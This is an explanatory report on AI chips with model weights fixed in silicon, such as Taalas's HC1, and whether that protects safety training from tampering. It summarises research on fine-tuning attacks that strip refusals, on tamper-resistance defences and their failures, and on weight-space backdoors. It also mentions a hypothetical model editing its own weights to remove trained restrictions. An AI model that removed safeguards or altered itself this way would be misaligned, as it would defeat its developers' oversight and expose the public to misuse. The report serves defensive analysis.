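# Model weights fixed in silicon: protection against tampering and the loss of safety updates

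## What does it mean to fix a model's weights in silicon?

A hardwired AI chip is a processor whose circuitry contains the weights of one particular AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Most computers store them in a file, which an operator copies into memory and can replace at any time. In a hardwired chip, the factory builds the weights into the pattern of wires and transistors, and nobody can rewrite them afterwards. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the 1980s. In February 2026, the Toronto start-up Taalas applied it to a modern language model by releasing HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in.

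Engineers pursue such chips for speed and low energy use. The design also affects safety, because developers put much of a model's resistance to misuse into its weights and repair a faulty model largely by changing them.

### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

A computer running a language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by numbers called weights and adds up the products. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The computer uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. The model's knowledge and its habits, such as declining to help with a weapon, are spread across all the weights, and no single weight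 stands for a fact or a rule.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs the model on a large amount of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data, which changes its weights or adds new ones. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can use it for other purposes.

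Inference means running the trained model to produce output. It does not change the weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from a chat. The computer does keep a record of the conversation, because a step of the calculation called attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones. This record, called the KV cache, holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". It grows during the conversation, and the computer discards it at the end.

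### Where a GPU keeps a model, and where a hardwired chip does

Most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which can run any model that fits in their memory. At start-up, the machine copies the weights into high-bandwidth memory, stacks of rewritable memory beside the processor. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), who design chips at the company Exstill, note in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that a typical language model multiplies every weight once per token, so the processor has to fetch gigabytes from memory for each token. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, calculates the energy this takes for a model with seven billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits. Moving one bit takes about 20 trillionths of a joule, so fetching the weights takes about 2.24 joules per token, before any arithmetic.

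That traffic is why engineers want a different kind of chip. For safety, the important fact about a GPU is that its memory can be rewritten. An operator can install a corrected model, or one whose refusals somebody has trained away, by the same operation of writing different numbers to the same memory.

Li reasons that the weights of a released model are constants, so a chip need not treat them as data. The classic way to build constants into a chip is mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory sets. A factory prints each layer of a chip using a stencil called a photomask, and in mask ROM the pattern on the masks determines what each memory cell contains. One of Li's inspirations is the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s, which used read-only memory. Software cannot overwrite a mask ROM cell because the chip has no circuit for writing to it.

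A chip with fixed weights still needs rewritable memory, either on the chip or next to it, because the KV cache is new in every conversation. Wright and colleagues treat this as a limit on efficiency, since hardwiring removes the work of fetching the weights but not the work of handling the cache or computing attention. The need for rewritable memory also limits how much of the system can be fixed in silicon.

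### Taalas's HC1

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1, the first product from Taalas, as a technology demonstrator that can run only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, offered HC1 as a chatbot demonstration and as a service for developers. He had picked Llama 3.1 8B because it was small and openly available. The model was already old by then, since Meta had released it in mid-2024.

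HC1 has two kinds of memory. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that a "mask ROM recall fabric" holds the model and its weights, alongside a second fabric of SRAM. SRAM is fast, rewritable on-chip memory. In HC1 it holds the KV cache and any adapters (also called LoRAs), which are small sets of extra weights that change how a fixed model behaves. Customers can also choose how much text the model takes into account at once, but the original model's eight billion weights are fixed.

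The details of how the ROM works are a trade secret. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the associated multiplication, which would explain how eight billion weights fit on one 815-square-millimetre chip. Outsiders cannot check this claim. The four-bit figure also seems inconsistent with his launch post, where he described the first generation's basic number format as 3-bit. He may have been describing the second generation, which uses a standard 4-bit format.

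Storing weights in so few bits also means rounding them, which is called quantisation. Three bits can represent eight values and six bits can represent sixty-four, while the 16-bit formats in which developers commonly release models can represent tens of thousands. HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic concedes that the result is somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU. According to heise online, nobody yet knows how much worse it is on tasks harder than simple chat. The chip therefore permanently holds a rounded version of the Llama that Meta published, and a safety test of the published weights tests a slightly different model.

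Taalas claims that its hardware generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best rival, while costing a twentieth as much to build and using a tenth of the power. Heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public demonstration but found no independent benchmarks.

To put a different model, or a corrected version of the same one, into the hardware, Taalas has to make a new version of the chip, which engineers call a re-spin. The Next Platform reports that only two layers of metal change from one model to the next, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total at more than a hundred layers. Bajic claims that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months.

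According to The Next Platform, those two months run from receiving the weights to having working cards that a customer can plug into a server. SiliconANGLE reports that they run only to tape-out, when the designer hands the finished design to the factory. Manufacture comes after tape-out, so a new model would take longer to arrive if SiliconANGLE is right. Both figures come from the company, and little public evidence supports them. In February, Bajic expected a second model, a mid-sized reasoning model, in the company's laboratories by spring, and a frontier model on the second-generation platform, HC2, by winter. Kharya said that a next-generation chip would hold up to 20 billion weights, and that a model with trillions of weights would need a few tens of chips. Six months later, SiliconANGLE was still calling HC1 a test chip and describing HC2 by the size of model it is meant to run.

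By then AMD had agreed to buy Taalas. AMD (2026) announced the definitive agreement on 6 August 2026. It plans to use the technology in its AI accelerators and to build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. AMD declared the purchase complete on 17 November, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* for the Korean news site inews24. The report cites AMD's quarterly filing for the price, about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on conditions. A Russian report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, adds that AMD has not disclosed which future accelerators will use the technology or when they will go on sale. A large manufacturer now plans to sell hardwired chips, but nobody outside AMD can tell how many there will be. The combined systems AMD describes would put a frozen model next to GPUs that can run any other model.

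### Three designs that exist on paper

HC1 is the only chip discussed here that has been manufactured. Three research designs show other ways of freezing weights, and their performance figures come from layouts, simulations or rough calculations.

The most fully worked-out design is the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to hardwire gpt-oss 120B, which has fifteen times as many weights as the model in HC1. They estimate that the obvious method, giving each weight its own small multiplying circuit, would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, spread over more than 200 chips, all different. Each chip would need its own set of photomasks at around $30 million a set, so the masks alone would cost about $6 billion.

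Liu and colleagues instead store the weights in the wiring. The weights of gpt-oss have four bits, so each takes one of only sixteen values. A single artificial neuron in the model combines 2,880 inputs, so many of them must share a weight. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with weights 3, 5 and 3. An ordinary circuit computes 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ with three multiplications. Liu and colleagues' circuit has one region for each possible weight value. Wires lead x₁ and x₃ to the region for 3 and x₂ to the region for 5. Each region adds its inputs and multiplies the sum once, which gives the same answer, 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂. A neuron with 2,880 inputs then needs sixteen multiplications instead of 2,880. The chip doesn't store the weights as numbers, because the region each wire leads to determines the weight of its input.

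The wires that differ from chip to chip sit in four of the upper metal layers, which factories can print with older and cheaper equipment. All sixteen chips of the design can therefore share 60 of their 70 photomasks. Liu and colleagues estimate, from a detailed layout for a 5-nanometre process, that the first version would cost $184 million and a re-spin that changes only the weights would cost $44.3 million. Their cost comparison with GPUs assumes one such re-spin a year. Taalas has given no comparable price, though Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as a customised batch of its chips.

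Li's own design, the Immutable Tensor Architecture, goes furthest by removing all rewritable memory from the chip. Each weight becomes a small fixed circuit of shifts and additions. To multiply by 0.375, for example, the circuit adds a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. This takes one adder instead of a general multiplier of about 250 logic gates. The design also drops weights close to zero, typically 15 to 25 per cent of the total, so here too the frozen model differs slightly from the released one.

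Anything that varies then has to be handled off the chip. In Li's scheme the host, the ordinary computer the chip plugs into, turns text into tokens, keeps the KV cache, carries out the attention step in every layer and picks each next token. The chip does the heavy multiplication in between and keeps no state. An adapter can't be added to such a chip, but the host handles the model's internal signals at every layer, in software that the host's owner can change.

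Li's evidence is a mathematical model of the chip plus a small prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. The mathematical model predicted that fixed multipliers would need 4.85 times less logic than general ones, but the saving measured on the prototype was 1.81 times. The design is still at an early stage. For example, Li's count of 832 kilobytes of traffic between chip and host for each token leaves out the "query" vectors, which the host would also need to compute attention.

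Wright and colleagues propose a more distant possibility, a Physical Foundation Model, which is a device whose own physics carries out the calculation. Their worked example is a block of glass with tiny variations in how strongly it bends light. Pulses of light carry the input in, the variations act as the weights, and detectors on the far side read the output. Their perspective paper uses back-of-the-envelope estimates to suggest that such devices might one day hold a thousand or even a million times as many weights as the largest current models. They imagine makers releasing new hardware about once a year, in step with new models, and assume that programmable electronics would surround the fixed part to adapt it to particular tasks. They also allow for designs in which a small fraction of the weights can still be updated. HC1 already has a roughly similar arrangement in digital form.

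### Chips that fix only the architecture

Several other chips sound similar, but their weights can be changed. A designer can build a model's architecture, the plan of its calculation (how many layers, how wide, in what order), into the circuits while leaving the weights loadable. Manohararajah and Thangarasa do this in Exstill's design, which no factory has yet made. It keeps the weights and every user's KV cache on the chip, with no external memory, so it resembles HC1 from the outside, but its on-chip memory is rewritable. Exstill has trained a family of models to run on the one architecture, including a writing aid for larger models and a guard that screens prompts for harmful content. Models of the same size differ only in their weights, so moving the chip to a new task takes a training run but no new silicon. Liu and colleagues mention related commercial chips. Groq and Cerebras load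 weights into large on-chip SRAM, and Etched builds the general plan of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into its circuits. A company's description of "weights on the chip" or a "model built into the chip" is therefore not enough to show that the weights cannot change.

The difference determines what people can do to the model later. On Exstill's design, as on a GPU, whoever controls the loading can install weights with the safeguards trained out, and the developer can distribute repaired weights the same way. The weights in HC1's mask ROM are hardwired, so nobody can fine-tune the refusals out of them or patch them. If users discover a jailbreak, an input that makes the unmodified model do what its safeguards should prevent, or if the model turns out to hold hazardous knowledge or to behave in ways its developers did not intend, the fault stays in the weights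 until somebody makes a new chip and replaces the old one. However, an adapter loaded into HC1's SRAM can change the model's behaviour without changing the frozen weights. Such an adapter could repair the model or strip its safeguards.

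## How well do safeguards survive when weights can be changed?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect it by controlling who has access, screening prompts and filtering answers. It can also train protection into the weights, either through refusal training or through unlearning, which removes specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model. If the company publishes the weights, only the trained-in protection goes with them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can be run without the developer's access controls or filters.

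Safeguards added by training are stored in a model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the safeguards. Researchers call this tampering, a term that also covers interfering with the signals passed between a model's layers during inference. The usual method is fine-tuning, and researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights) it withstands.

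In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on as few as ten examples and got it to comply with requests it had previously refused, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. OpenAI kept the model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. Qi's group also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, so customers could damage the safeguards unintentionally.

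Developers of open-weight models have published little about this risk. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that these developers test comprehensively for what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. Che and colleagues note that the safety tests Meta reported running before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. HC1's model belongs to the Llama 3 family.

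### What tampering does to current models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The study came out in February 2026 and appeared in the proceedings of the KDD data-mining conference that August, so the August finding about safeguards removed from 21 models comes from the same experiment.

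For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search over 40 settings. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers, provided the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes attacks that strip a model's refusals but damage it so badly that it is little use to an attacker. Without the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy on the test from 59 to 18 per cent. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. A high score does not mean that the answer is correct or would help anybody cause harm.

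All 21 models gave way to at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74 in every case. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attacks differed less than one might expect:

| Type of attack | Mean harmfulness afterwards (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that teaches the model to give in to a jailbreak (three variants) | 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 |
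| Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in other languages | 0.76 |

Two further attacks fine-tuned models on harmless data, which also raised harmfulness, but by much less. Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 after these attacks, against 0.85 after the malicious ones. The ninth attack left the weights alone and disturbed the model's internal signals during inference. Its effect on models of 7 to 8 billion weights was comparatively mild, but such attacks still matter. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or internal signals takes far fewer resources.

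Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B Instruct on 64 harmful examples, and the models reached 0.86 and 0.93. The 8-billion-weight models from the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83 under the same type of attack. This search was smaller, with 30 settings per attack and only one or two attacks per model, so it shows that the larger models are vulnerable but not how they would fare against all nine attacks.

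### Training a model to resist tampering

Since fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary safety training, several groups have tried to train models whose safeguards survive it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Unlike ordinary training, which improves the model's current behavior, TAR improves how the model would behave after an attack.

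Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge they use a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal signals when it reads hazardous text. They then run two nested loops. In the inner loop, the computer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps on one of several kinds of data. In the outer loop, it measures how well the safeguard held in the attacked version, works out which changes to the weights would have made it hold better, and applies those changes to the version from before the attack. It repeats the outer loop 750 times. Training therefore searches for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

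λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is a penalty that grows as the attack restores what the safeguard suppressed, and E averages it over the simulated attackers. L₂ is a penalty for losing general ability, measured on harmless text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between durability and usefulness. Tracing the effect of each weight through all 64 steps of an attack may not be feasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

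The choice of L₁ made a large difference. An earlier method maximized the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, so that after the attack the model spreads its guesses about the next token of a hazardous text as evenly as it can. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every stage of the 64-step attack.

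TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct with the WMDP benchmark, which uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. RMU, an established unlearning method, cut this to 31.2 per cent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9 per cent. With TAR, the score was 28.1 per cent before the attacks and 35.2 per cent after them, averaged over 26 attacks that mostly ran for 500 steps.

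Results varied widely around that average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the score at 30 per cent or lower, but six pushed it above 50, and the strongest reached 68, close to the level of the unprotected model. An attacker can try all 26 and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning through small adapters and against some training settings that the simulated attackers had not used. The protection also reduced the model's general ability, with accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions falling from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent in the biology version. The gain was small when they applied TAR to refusals instead of knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for the model with ordinary refusal training.

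The preprint of the TAR paper (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-ran some of those attacks for *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the protected model, code and settings that Tamirisa's group had released. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change chance elements of fine-tuning such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed alone made the defence fail in some runs. The published version of the TAR paper reports resistance to "hundreds of steps", and its acknowledgements thank five of the retesters for useful discussions.

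Qi and colleagues also found RepNoise less robust than reported. This defence pushes a model's internal signals towards random noise when it processes harmful text. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the training speeds the developers had tested, the worst of Qi's five runs left the model almost as harmful as a Llama 2 model without the defence. Small changes to the training software or to the wording around the test questions could also change the results drastically.

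Qi and colleagues allow that both methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and their findings don't cover every possible defence. They object to how broad the claims for the methods are. They want developers of model safeguards to state limits as precisely as safe ratings do, and give the example of a TL-15 label, which means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

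Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences hold for only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Casper also co-authored the Hossain study, whose own measurements support the review's conclusion. The ready-made TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the unprotected Llama 3 8B Instruct, but it answered only 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient marking scheme raised the figure to 24 per cent.

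Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8-billion-weight models. No defence withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. Four changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10 per cent, but harmfulness largely persisted. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

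The defences did better when the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues limited an attacker to 64 steps with data that was only 2 per cent harmful, and tuned the defences to that attack. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Current defences may therefore protect a model from a careless customer or a little contaminated data. Under full-strength fine-tuning, however, the same models' harmfulness rose to 0.82 or more.

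### How much a physical barrier could add

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove it, which should protect better. To test whether the knowledge is gone, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried to recover it with eleven attacks. Five attacks used only the prompt, two disturbed the model's internal signals, and four changed its weights. Fine-tuning was especially effective and undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps.

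Che and colleagues' experiment also gives the best available estimate of how much protection a hardwired chip might offer. Someone who cannot change a model's weights can still write prompts, so the difference between the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack indicates roughly how much protection comes from blocking access to the model's internals. The table shows the percentage of hazardous-biology questions answered correctly by the original model and under four of the eight methods. The last column gives a score for the model's conversation quality before any attack.

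| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

TAR held up best, but the model it protected could barely converse. One other method, which the table omits, also left the model struggling to write fluently. Averaged over the remaining six methods, accuracy was 28 per cent after unlearning, 33.5 per cent after the best prompt attack and 64.5 per cent after the best tampering attack. Prompts recovered about an eighth of the accuracy that unlearning had suppressed, and tampering recovered nearly seven eighths. After unlearning, then, most of the measured danger comes from access to the model's internals.

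That estimate probably makes the chip look safer than it is. Prompt attacks give only a lower limit on what a model can be made to do, as Che and colleagues stress, and someone may find better ones after the chip has left the factory. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, and that models more vulnerable to one tended to be more vulnerable to the other. Some of the tampering in their tests changed internal signals instead of weights, and fixing the weights does not by itself prevent that. Nobody ran these tests on a hardwired chip. HC1 stores its weights in very few bits, and the paper cites work showing that quantisation can weaken unlearning, so manufacturing the chip could undo part of the safeguard.

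The benefit also depends on what the manufacturer freezes. In the first row of the table, prompts extract at least as much as tampering does because nobody had removed the knowledge to begin with, so blocking weight changes would not have protected it. Refusals show a similar pattern. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack, so building that model into a chip would have prevented the increase but kept most of the harmfulness. They did not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a method that leaves less for an attacker to recover.

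Fixing weights in silicon protects a model's safeguards from tampering only if the attacker has no other copy of the weights. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model Taalas built into its HC1 chip, and fine-tune it on a GPU.

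## What does freezing the weights prevent, and what does it leave possible?

The effects of freezing are easiest to see on a chip with no adapter slot, such as Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture, where the factory fixes every weight and nobody can add new ones. HC1 does not quite fit, because customers can load adapters into its SRAM. The table covers ten threats to a chip with no adapter slot. Its entries are deductions from how the chips work, not results of attacks on real hardwired chips.

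| Threat | Does freezing the weights stop it? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the safeguards away | Yes, on the chip | Fine-tuning another copy of the weights on other hardware |
| Overwriting the weights in memory | Yes | Interfering with the rewritable memory that holds the conversation |
| A poisoned update | Yes, after manufacture | Poisoning the weights before manufacture |
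| A model altering its own weights | Yes, on the chip | Altering a copy elsewhere, if the model can reach one |
| Copying the model | Partly | Obtaining more chips, or recovering the weights at some expense |
| Altering the model's internal signals | Depends on the design | Interference by whoever controls the host, where the host handles the signals |
| Jailbreaks | No | The same jailbreak works on every chip with the same weights |
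| Dangerous information in the prompt | No | The model can work with any text a user supplies |
| Removing filters that run outside the chip | No | Whoever controls the host can switch them off |
| Use inside a larger harmful system | No | Each request may look harmless |

### Changes to the weights

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly and stores the new values. A chip with no circuit for writing to its weights cannot store them, so eight of the nine attacks that Hossain and colleagues tested would not work on it. Such a chip also could not support paid fine-tuning services like OpenAI's. Companies screen the data that customers submit to these services, but Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can craft data that passes the screening and still makes the model harmful.

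An attacker with physical access to ordinary memory could change a model's weights without fine-tuning, by flipping a few bits. This might make the model less accurate or cause it to misclassify particular inputs. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on the AI processors of small devices, keeps the weights encrypted in memory. Encryption hides the weights from a thief but does not show whether somebody has altered them, so the flipped bits could go unnoticed. Mask ROM prevents this attack because its bits cannot be rewritten. The KV cache remains exposed, but tampering there affects only one conversation and disappears when it ends.

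Updates give an attacker another opening, because the channel that delivers a repaired model can also deliver a sabotaged one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who replaces the real model file with a modified one. The attacker could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the file on its way to the user. The new file might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-weight models are especially exposed to this because many people, often in different countries, modify and redistribute them.

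A hardwired chip never loads a new model, so this kind of attack stops working once the factory has made the chip. Before then, it is more serious than usual, because a backdoor in the original weights file, or one that somebody added while converting the file into a wiring pattern, would end up in every chip made from that pattern, and no update could remove it.

Some AI safety researchers also worry that a capable model with control of its own computer might change its own weights, for instance to remove a restriction its developers trained into it. Evidence on this is indirect. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models vary substantially in their ability to edit another model's weights directly. A model on a hardwired chip could not edit itself, even if it gained full control of the host. It might still alter a copy of its weights stored elsewhere,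 if it could also get a GPU to run the copy.

### Copying

Anyone who has a weights file can easily copy it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who stops distributing an open-weight model cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Companies with private models therefore look for ways to tie the weights to particular hardware, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares several. A company can encrypt the weights so that only approved processors can decrypt them, or make the calculation depend on tiny physical differences between chips, so that the weights work properly on only one device. Taalas's method goes further because the customer never receives a weights file.

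In the blog post *AI baked into silicon* (2026), Falk argues that hardwired chips have much in common with open-weight models when it comes to misuse, since in both cases the maker cannot log what people do with the model or withdraw their access. But one downloaded file can supply millions of people, whereas anyone who wants to misuse a hardwired chip has to get hold of a physical one.

If Falk is right, the number of chips limits how much misuse is possible, and the manufacturer knows that number and can choose its customers. That limit could still be high, because The Next Platform thought it might make sense for a customer to order between a few hundred thousand and a few million chips. Buyers can also resell them. The model can also be copied. Li estimates that recovering the weights by dismantling a chip would cost more than $50,000, compared with at most about $2,000 for copying them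 from a GPU system. Owners can also collect a chip's answers and train another model to imitate them, although the imitation may be worse.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

A jailbreak changes only the input, so fixing the weights does not prevent it. Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Developers cannot find every jailbreak before release because there are too many possible prompts to try. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A jailbreak that works on one chip works on every chip with the same weights until somebody adds a protection outside the weights or replaces the chip.

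Users can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. If a developer used unlearning to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a model before sending it to the factory, a user who has a technical document on the subject can still paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain it, summarise it or find mistakes. The text enters the KV cache, and the model draws on it at every later token without any change to the weights. How much this helps the user depends on how well the model reasons about unfamiliar material, so HC1's small model would probably help less than a large one. The model might refuse the request, but a jailbreak could get around the refusal.

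Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, and Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Building the model into a chip does not change this, because the filters still run on the host. A manufacturer could also hardwire a filter, for instance a guard model like Exstill's, but the host's software could still skip it unless the manufacturer built both models into one chip with no way around the guard.

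A model can also do harm without receiving a harmful request. Someone running a fraud might ask it only to translate a paragraph or make a letter sound friendlier, while other software chooses the victims and sends the messages. This requires no change to the weights, and the model may have no reason to refuse. Hardwired chips are well suited to this kind of bulk work because they are fast. At the 17,000 tokens per second that Taalas claims, one HC1 could write more than fifty 300-token messages every second.

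Whether an attacker can reach the model's internal signals depends on the design. In the Immutable Tensor Architecture, the host handles these signals between steps of the calculation, so whoever controls the host can alter them to change the model's behaviour, even though the weights stay fixed. HC1 does more of the work on the chip, including handling the KV cache. However, The Next Platform reports that Taalas plans to run larger models across several cards, which would exchange signals over PCI-Express, the standard connection between the parts of a server. To judge how much protection a frozen chip offers, a buyer therefore needs to know which parts of the calculation leave the chip, as well as whether the weights can change.

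### When anyone can download the same weights

The weights in HC1 are also free to download, so an attacker can fine-tune a downloaded copy instead of tampering with the chip. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The research designs have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues planned their chips around gpt-oss 120B, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month. Li based his estimates on Llama 2 7B and TinyLlama, which are also openly available. The Next Platform speculated that OpenAI or Anthropic might order chips for their private models, but it described no such order. Chips carrying private models, for which the security argument would be strongest, are therefore still hypothetical.

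Freezing the weights can protect people who rely on a particular chip, even if anyone can download the same weights. Suppose a hospital uses a hardwired model to summarise patients' notes. Someone who wants a harmful model for personal use can fine-tune a downloaded copy, but that doesn't affect the hospital's summaries. To corrupt those, an attacker can't simply change the weights on the hospital's chip. They could still break into the host and send the notes to an altered model elsewhere, so the hospital also needs to be sure that its answers come from the chip.

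The attacker loses the chip's speed, because a fine-tuned copy has to run on other hardware, which is much slower if Taalas's figures are right. That may matter to someone who wants to produce text in bulk, but it hardly hinders someone who wants a few dangerous answers.

Keeping the weights private would restore the protection, though probably not for the whole life of the chip. An attacker who cannot get the frozen model may be able to download another that is just as capable and remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading private ones, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months. If that gap persists and a chip holding a leading private model is used for three years, open-weight models of similar general ability will be available for at least two of those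 years. Private weights would still protect any specialised knowledge that open models lack. The weights would also have to stay private during manufacture, when the chip designer and the factory both handle a wiring pattern that encodes them.

### Who holds the chip

How much these threats matter depends on who controls the chip and the computer around it. Three arrangements are likely, and they differ in what the model's users can access.

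**Chips run by the developer.** The company that offers the model keeps the chips in its own data centre, and customers send prompts over a network. Taalas's service for HC1 works this way. The model is Meta's, so "developer" here means the company responsible for the service. That company controls the host, can filter and log requests, and can close a customer's account. Even if the service ran on GPUs, customers could not rewrite the weights unless the company sold fine-tuning, so freezing adds little protection against them. It mainly guards against intruders and disloyal staff. Jailbreaks remain a problem, but the company can change its filters when it discovers one.

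**When a developer sells or gives chips to another organisation or state**, the recipient installs them in its own machines and controls the host, the filters and the chips. The developer may see nothing of how they are used. Freezing private weights could make the most difference here, because the recipient could retrain the model if it ran on GPUs. Falk imagines a country buying a million chips with a model adapted to its language and culture. The country could run public services without depending on a foreign supplier, but could not use the chips to run other models, such as ones built for military purposes. It could still use the model it has for military work, if the model complied or somebody found a jailbreak.

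A state also has more time and money to attack the hardware than most criminals do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that existing protections, which isolate a model in a secure part of an ordinary processor, were not designed to withstand sustained attacks from highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with a very limited connection to the outside. A hardwired chip that does the whole calculation internally would have some of these features. But fixing the weights does not make a chip hard to open or probe, so the manufacturer would have to add that protection separately. Li's design is further from the proposal because it shares the calculation with a host that the recipient owns.

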